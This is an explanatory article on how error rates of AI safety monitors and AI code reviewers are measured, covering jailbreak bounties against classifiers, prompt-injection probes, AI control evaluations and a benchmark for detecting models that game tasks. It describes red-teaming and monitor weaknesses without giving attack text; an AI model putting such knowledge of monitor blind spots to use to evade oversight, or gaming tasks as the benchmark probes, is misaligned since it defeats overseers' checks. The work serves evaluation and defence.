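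Kramár and colleagues report both false positives and false negatives for long prompts, which makes the failures much easier to interpret. Their longest prompts contained around a million tokens, mostly ordinary code.

| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0% | 88% |
| Same kind of probe, scored by its most suspicious tokens | 44% | 0% |
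| Highest average over any ten-token window | 1.2% | 3% |

The second probe has the highest catch rate, but it would also flag almost half of a programmer's long, harmless requests. The researchers selected the third probe for further tests.

The choice of harmless cases can matter as much as their number. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that look for prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material that an agent reads. Across six models, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of matched harmless twins and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the probes still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks. A test without the harmless twins and look-alikes would have missed most of this difference.

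The same paper also states a base rate, assuming that 1% of the tool outputs an agent reads are attacks. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second check. With about the same number of checks, the new probes stopped a median of 95% of successful attacks and the standard ones stopped 79%. These figures assume that the second check never misses an attack, so they are upper limits for the whole system.

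### What Anthropic's classifiers refused

The early prototype in Sharma and colleagues' paper resisted attack well but refused far too much. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractically high. A system that refused 44% of questions at random would answer all ten on the first try only 0.3% of the time. Attackers could retry, so the result is still evidence that the prototype did better than random refusal, but it is not evidence that a system with a practical refusal rate would resist attack as well.

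Later versions refused much less. One that covered the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Another, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger than this average for questions about chemistry.

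The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of the attacks in the held-out test, compared with 14% for the underlying model without classifiers. The classifiers also blocked more attacks and added fewer refusals than three alternatives made by prompting a larger model, so this comparison didn't need matched false-positive rates.

The researchers chose thresholds that maximised the true-positive rate within three limits on the false-positive rate: an increase of at most 0.5 points on longer WildChat conversations, a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat questions, and an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The separate limits reflect a judgment that false alarms matter less on suspicious-looking prompts than on ordinary conversations.

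*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, which don't quite measure the same thing. The 0.38% is the increase over the model's own refusals from a classifier that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that a broader system flagged. A closer comparison is with the paper's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that measure, the final system cut refusals by about a third, rather than the almost seven-eighths that the first comparison implies.

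| System | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities / attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Final system with probes | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

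A serious vulnerability is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. The intervals calculated from the counts overlap considerably. If the final system were as easy to break as the older design, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least this good. The number of vulnerabilities per query also isn't a miss rate, because it depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between rounds, which makes the systems harder to compare. The evidence that the final system uses less computation is much stronger, since it needed about a thirtieth of the older design's extra computation.

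Before comparing the classifiers, Anthropic set their thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of the WildChat dataset. This is good practice, but the rates didn't stay matched on other data. The first two systems in the table had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as often as the other on live traffic. A probe with the same 0.1% rate on WildChat also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

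### How much a false alarm counts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues publish full curves and the logarithmic area described earlier, so they don't have to choose a single FPR. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as running a separate classifier that used a quarter of the main model's compute. The performance of the better probes fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. All the monitors were tested on the same cases, so readers can compare them at whatever FPR they can tolerate.

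The logarithmic area covers FPRs up to 10%. That range may be relevant even to a service that can refuse only 0.1% of its traffic, because a monitor that flags 2% of these deliberately hard test prompts might flag far fewer ordinary ones.

Kramár and colleagues instead combine the errors into one score. They divide harmless prompts into ordinary ones and borderline ones, such as legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Their published scores fit the formula

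error = (50 × ordinary FPR + 5 × miss rate + 2 × borderline FPR) / 57,

where each rate is an average over the test sets of that kind. One percentage point of ordinary FPR therefore counts as much as ten points of miss rate.

The score gives one point of FPR the same weight as ten points of miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, the number of false alarms that equal one miss depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks and nearly all the rest are ordinary. Ten points of miss rate are ten missed attacks, and one point of FPR is about 1,000 false alarms, so a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, a miss would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

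Which monitor ranks first also depends on the choice of weights. An appendix repeats the main comparison with a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5, and adjusts the probes' thresholds for the new weight.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe, miss weight 5 | Selected probe, miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, short ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| FPR, short borderline prompts | 14.1% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
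| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Weighted error, miss weight 5 | 2.0% | 2.6% | |
| Weighted error, miss weight 1 | 1.3% | | 0.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor with a fixed prompt, scores better than the probe when misses have a weight of 5 and worse when they have a weight of 1. The researchers started with 1, found that it led to extremely high miss rates, and switched to 5. The change put their own probe behind Flash, so they can hardly have made it to favor the probe. They warn that the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, which for many uses would matter more than either score.

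### Thousands of attacks from a few requests

The large counts of bad cases overstate how varied the tests are, because many of the cases are variations on the same request. All 5,681 attacks in the held-out test by Sharma and colleagues aim at the same ten questions. Kramár and colleagues produced their 17,108 jailbreaks by applying a list of known techniques to at most 918 harmful prompts. This is a sensible way to test whether a monitor recognizes a request in many disguises. It gives much less information about how the monitor would handle a new request, and adding more disguises wouldn't help.

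Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that, in data released with an earlier detector, the examples of one kind of attack all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it. They built 850 replacements, each with a different request. They interpret their true positive rates as rates of detecting attack prompts, not of preventing harm, because a manual check showed that the available labels didn't reliably indicate whether an answer was dangerous.

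Readers can sometimes work out from a printed rate how many cases the researchers used. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long attacks in their test set, but they report a 6.06% miss rate for Flash on long attacks, and no whole number of misses out of 1,718 gives that rate. It matches 14 out of 231, and nearly all the other miss rates in that column are also multiples of 1/231. The researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which probably explains the smaller number. With 231 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 4% to 10%.

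Cunningham, Peng and colleagues took about 2,500 of their harmful prompts from attacks on an earlier system, keeping only those whose answers another monitor, a classifier, had judged harmful. This selection leaves out any successful attack that the classifier missed.

Attacks that wouldn't have worked anyway can inflate a safety score. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their attackers' prompts against several versions of a model. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary version, and 0.5% against a version with both classifiers. The version with classifiers withstood 99.5% of the attacks, but the one without safety training already withstood 84%. Of the attacks that would have worked on the ordinary version, the classifiers stopped about 96%. The researchers think many attacks failed because the attackers changed the question's meaning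 while trying to disguise it. For their held-out test, they removed prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training.

Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm, has a similar problem. Papers in this field often fix the number of cases that people can review, or an FPR such as 1%, before comparing monitors. This is good practice, but the papers often report a safety score for the whole system, which depends on the attacks as well as the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches half of all attacks. The system is safe 90% of the time if 20% of the attacks would succeed without the monitor, but only 60% of the time if 80% would.

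### Why researchers report results this way

Some uses of a test require a single number. Kramár and colleagues automatically searched about 2,500 probe designs, and they trained each probe in their main comparison 100 times from different starting points and kept the best version. Both processes require a rule for ranking the candidates. The researchers also tried strict limits on the FPR, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in the FPR could make the score jump suddenly. A public leaderboard also requires a single score, and the g-mean is used for this in research on chain-of-thought monitoring.

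Reliable labels are scarce too. When a model does a task badly, it is often impossible to tell whether it was cheating or incompetent. *AutoMonitor-Bench* therefore puts temptations to cheat into the prompts, and labels a response as gaming only if two reviewers agree. The paper acknowledges that the planted temptations make the cases less natural. They probably also make the cases easier to judge than real ones, but without clear labels neither error rate would mean much.

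The most realistic harmless cases are usually private. Anthropic measured refusals on its customers' conversations, and Google DeepMind used traffic from its own products after removing personal information. Publishing those conversations would be a serious breach of privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Researchers can all use WildChat instead, though it is an imperfect substitute. A company can still publish how many private cases it used and what share the monitor flagged, as Sharma and colleagues did for their 5,000 conversations.

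## How claims for AI code reviewers and vulnerability finders measure up

Makers of AI code reviewers usually advertise how many bugs their products find. That suits their marketing, but TPR and FPR are also hard to measure on real code. Measuring TPR requires a list of every bug in a program, which nobody has. For FPR, they would need code that is known to be safe, and even an old, well-used program may have undiscovered bugs.

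*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) describes a tool that reads a web application's source code and looks for broken access control, which lets users see or change things they have no right to. The tool found 19 of 30 publicly disclosed flaws in 25 open-source projects, a true positive rate of 63%, with an interval from 44% to 80%. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test because "a rate needs safe cases and real applications do not supply them".

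The list of disclosed flaws was probably far from complete. The tool produced an average of 77 reports for each flaw on the list, and a second model checked a sample of the reports against the code and confirmed about half. At that rate, nearly 40 reports per listed flaw would be confirmed, though several may describe the same flaw.

The researchers could treat one kind of code as safe, the version in which each project had fixed the disclosed flaw. For two of its 19 catches, the tool reported the same flaw in the fixed version, so Duarte and colleagues also give a stricter score of 17. This is a good check, but it can't provide a general false positive rate because each fixed version is only known to be free of that one flaw.

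### What sellers report instead

Some published figures only measure how much a reviewer writes. Anthropic reports that its reviewer posted findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues each. The share of the company's changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A reviewer that commented on everything would raise both shares to 100%.

Other figures measure how engineers react. Anthropic reports that under 1% of findings are "marked incorrect", which a company spokesperson told VentureBeat means that an engineer actively resolved the comment without fixing the problem. OpenAI uses a more demanding measure for its own reviewer, the share of comments that lead authors to change their code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 52.7%.

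The same reviewer could have 53% of its comments lead to a change and 1% marked incorrect, if engineers ignore the other 46%. Neither figure measures precision, because engineers sometimes ignore real bugs and sometimes change harmless code when that is quicker than arguing.

Precision, measured by having someone check each comment, doesn't account for the bugs a reviewer misses. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewers on 174 real changes, each of which had introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, or about 14. The best reviewers found about a third. "Useful" is a loose standard that includes suggestions about style, and when three expert developers labelled a sample of comments, pairs of them agreed only 48% to 75% of the time. That disagreement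 can't explain the gap between Gemini's two scores.

Duarte and colleagues saw the same pattern. They gave an ordinary agent the same model as their tool and told it to audit each application in its own way. The agent had higher precision than the tool, 74% against 51%, but it made only about six reports per application and found three of the 30 flaws.

### Tests that include safe code

Testers can measure both the catch rate and the false alarm rate by writing the code themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released the Deception Benchmark in September 2026 and describes it in *The state of AI for security*. Models have to tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky, such as a database query that seems open to attack but handles the user's input safely. About half of the 9,695 scored samples are vulnerable. In 6,988 of the scored samples, a subtle fix separates the vulnerable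 version from the safe one. In the other 2,707, whether the code is vulnerable depends on the surrounding system, for instance on whether a network rule blocks the attack.

AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. One asked directly for a verdict, and the other, called "proof-of-exploit", set a higher bar for calling code vulnerable. Each model had one attempt per sample and no tools. The table shows six of the models.

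| Model | Direct prompt: TPR / FPR | Proof-of-exploit: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% / 99.0% | 79.4% / 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% / 92.5% | 76.9% / 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% / 95.7% | 83.6% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.9% / 84.2% | 55.8% / 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% / 81.0% | 66.4% / 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% / 41.5% | 83.2% / 24.9% |

With the direct prompt, Mistral Large ranks first of the six models by number of vulnerabilities found, and Claude Opus 5 ranks last. But Mistral Large found every vulnerability by flagging almost all the code as vulnerable. Opus 5 was by far the best at distinguishing vulnerable code from non-vulnerable code.

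With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 had almost the same false positive rate, about 10%, so their catch rates can be compared directly. GPT-5.4's catch rate was 10.6 percentage points higher. With the direct prompt, Llama's was slightly higher.

Choosing between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 is harder. Opus 5 is more accurate with the second prompt (79.3% against 77.7%), but that lead depends on half the samples being vulnerable. If only one sample in 100 were vulnerable, Opus 5 would catch about 17 more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.4 in 10,000 samples but raise about 1,470 more false alarms, roughly 87 for each extra catch.

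AWS's minimum for production use is an FPR and a miss rate both below 10%, and no model achieved both. The models' measured rates are a poor guide to how they would perform on ordinary code. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS made samples harder when models got them right and left out the easy ones. Most real code doesn't resemble an attack, so a model should raise fewer false alarms on it. AWS also acknowledges that it didn't test complete products, which can check their findings over several steps.

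The labels look sound. Several reviewers examined each one independently, and AWS moved disputed samples out of the scored set. A human check of 100 random samples found no errors, though a check of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%.

Duarte and colleagues also measured a false positive rate by running their tool on the OWASP Benchmark for Python, a set of small artificial programs, each known to be vulnerable or not. They ran it with two models on 677 cases, 240 of them vulnerable.

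| Type of flaw | MiniMax-2.5: TPR / FPR | Claude Sonnet 5: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 98% / 46% | 100% / 14% |
| Code injection (running a user's input as code) | 45% / 45% | 50% / 9% |
| Average of ten types | 85% / 42% | 95% / 14% |

On code injection, the tool did no better than chance with MiniMax-2.5. With Sonnet 5, it had a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate in all three rows, which a change of threshold can't achieve, but it cost 6.2 times as much to run. MiniMax-2.5 reported 1,258 problems and Sonnet 5 reported 798, so ranking the models by number of findings would have put the weaker one first.

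### The makers' own benchmarks

In *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), Greptile advertises that its reviewer caught 82% of 50 bugs, compared with 58% for Cursor's Bugbot, 54% for GitHub's Copilot, 44% for CodeRabbit and 6% for Graphite. Greptile took real bugs that projects had since fixed and resubmitted the changes that introduced them. A tool got credit for a catch only if it commented on the faulty line and explained the consequences. But false alarms didn't affect the score, and every tool ran at its default settings, so a tool that allows more comments by default would have an advantage. The size of that advantage can't be determined from the catch rates alone.

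Another maker, Augment, reused Greptile's 50 changes and added more known issues after a manual review. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that Augment's product then came first. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* found that every vendor with a published benchmark had won its own. DeepSource, which also sells code analysis, doesn't assume bad faith. Whoever designs a benchmark has to choose the projects, decide what counts as a real bug and score partial matches, and many small choices can add up to an advantage.

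CodeRabbit reports both catches and false alarms. In April 2026, Flores and Srivathsa compared a reviewer based on GPT-5.5 with the company's existing system on two test sets (*What changed in OpenAI GPT-5.5*).

| | Known issues found | Precision | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated set: GPT-5.5 | 79.2% | 40.6% | 75 |
| Curated set: existing system | 58.3% | 27.9% | 67 |
| Larger set: GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 13.2% | 722 |
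| Larger set: existing system | 55.0% | 11.6% | 558 |

Readers can use the reported comment counts to compare the two systems at an equal number of comments. On the curated set, if GPT-5.5's comments were discarded at random until 67 remained, it would still have at least 71% of the issues, well ahead of the existing system. But the set seems tiny. Both percentages fit a total of 24 issues, which would make the lead five bugs.

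If GPT-5.5's comments on the larger set were cut to 558, it could be left with as little as 50% of the issues, compared with 55% for the existing system. Its ten-point lead may therefore come entirely from commenting more. Precision did rise slightly, but it is calculated from comments rather than bugs, so a second comment about a bug already found can raise it.

CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) reports that Opus 5, at a high effort setting, found 55.2% of about 100 known issues from real projects, while CodeRabbit's production system found 61.1%. Among comments that called for action, Opus 5 had the higher precision, 39.3% against 35.2%. It also produced about four times as many nitpicks, and when those were included, its precision was lower, 28.6% against 32.8%. CodeRabbit has an interest in showing that its own mix of models beats a single one, and a gap of six issues in 100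 could be chance. Still, the figures let a buyer compare how many bugs each option misses and what share of its comments are unhelpful.

Greptile's more recent claim uses a benchmark from Martian, which doesn't sell a code reviewer. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) reports that Greptile led in July with an F1 of 60.8%, a precision of 76.2% and a recall of 50.6%. The benchmark uses recent code changes that the tools are unlikely to have seen in training. It counts a suggestion as correct if the developer then made a matching change, and calculates recall as the share of the developer's later fixes that the reviewer had suggested.

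This recall can be much higher than the TPR. Suppose a change has ten bugs. The reviewer points out three, a colleague notices a fourth, and the developer fixes all four. The reviewer's recall is 75%, although it found only 30% of the bugs. Which bugs are counted depends partly on the reviewer's own comments, which is the verification bias described earlier. Each tool also reviews different projects, so part of the difference in recall between tools may come from their customers.

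The top five tools' F1 scores were within 3.3 points of each other, and rankings that close can change quickly. In March, Nakatsugawa (2026) announced in *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* that CodeRabbit led the same benchmark with an F1 of 51.2%. By July its F1 had risen to 57.5%, but it had fallen to fifth.

Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a test with 580 issues, mostly planted, in 100 real code changes. A language model inserted one to three functional bugs into each change, so these bugs make up at most 300 of the issues. Most of the others break coding rules that Qodo wrote for each project. A reviewer designed to look only for bugs would therefore have low recall on this test, even though every tool could read the rules.

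Qodo later added Anthropic's reviewer to its comparison and reported that its own product had the same precision and higher recall. Comparing tools at the same precision is much better than comparing catch rates alone, although the tool with higher recall still raises more false alarms. That matters little here. Qodo's production version had a recall of 60% and a precision of 79%, so it raised only about one extra false alarm for every four extra catches.

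| Claim | Bugs | False alarms | Same number of comments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile, 2025 | 50 real ones, put back | Not scored | No |
| CodeRabbit on GPT-5.5 | Known issues in two sets | Precision and number of comments | No, but readers can adjust |
| Greptile on Martian's benchmark | Whatever developers went on to fix | Suggestions without a matching change | No, and on different projects |
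| Qodo against Anthropic | 580, mostly planted | Comments that match no listed issue | No, but at the same precision |

The last two rows show another difficulty with precision. Qodo's benchmark counts a comment about a real bug as a false alarm if the bug isn't on its list, and Martian's counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the developer ignores it.

### Real and invented bugs since CriticGPT

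The trade-off between finding real bugs and reporting false ones was already clear in 2024, when OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record them. CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

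McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors fell behind CriticGPT mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. Some of CriticGPT's lead may therefore reflect a lower threshold for commenting. Both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the experiment couldn't show how often CriticGPT would criticise clean code.

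CriticGPT had an adjustable setting that worked much like a threshold. The system generated a number of possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + k × number of passages criticised,

where the quality score came from a model trained on contractors' ratings. A higher k favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer inventions, so adding a person improved the trade-off itself.

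OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run code, which made it better at both finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues then deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They argue that a comment is worth posting only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let p be the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the extra damage from a false alarm. The expected gain is

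p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

which is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

If missing a real bug would waste three hours, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes, a comment needs only a 15% chance of being right to be worthwhile. If the fault is cosmetic and missing it would waste 15 minutes, the comment needs an 86% chance.

The trade-off is still easy to see in newer systems. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared a reviewer of that name with Claude Code, using 1,505 reference comments as the known issues. OpenCodeReview had a recall of 12% to 20% and a precision of 25% to 38%, depending on the model. With two of the models, Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% to 8%. Those rates imply that Claude Code made at least 4,000 comments with each model, while OpenCodeReview made about 700 to 1,100 in its busier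 configurations. The test doesn't show which tool would find more issues if both made the same number of comments.

### When each finding is cheap to confirm

A defender of bug counts could reply that false alarms hardly matter if a machine can filter them out. Suppose a vulnerability finder must supply a working attack with every report, and a script runs the attack on a copy of the program. V and F are then close to zero, so even a finding with a 1% chance of being right is worth testing. If two such tools search the same program with the same computing budget, the one with more distinct confirmed bugs is the better finder for that program, and the comparison doesn't require either tool's FPR.

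This is a good argument where such a test exists, but many findings don't come with one. Whether a user should be able to read a certain invoice depends on what the application's owners intended, so someone has to read the code and perhaps ask them. Duarte and colleagues' tool produced 77 reports per disclosed flaw, which would take about 13 hours to check at ten minutes each. Running the tool cost a median of $44, so the reader's time would probably be the larger expense. The tool also gave most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so the reader has little idea where to start. Duarte and colleagues didn't send their unchecked findings to the projects' maintainers, because sorting through them would have burdened volunteers.

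Requiring proof also filters out real bugs that are hard to demonstrate. AWS's test shows the direction of this effect, although its proof-of-exploit prompt only asked for a stricter judgment and ran no attacks. The prompt cut every model's FPR by 17 to 74 points, and the models then missed 7% to 44% of the vulnerabilities. A working test can also mislead if it checks for behaviour that nobody asked for, as some of the tests behind the labels that Shen and colleagues corrected did.

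Confirming a reviewer's findings doesn't show what it missed either. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but as AWS points out, no equivalent test proves that code is safe. This matters most when a team releases code because a review found nothing. Suppose one change in five contains a serious bug, and a reviewer catches a third of those bugs, as the best reviewers did in Pereira and colleagues' test. Even if the reviewer never raises a false alarm, a change that passes its review still has about a 14% chance of containing a serious bug.
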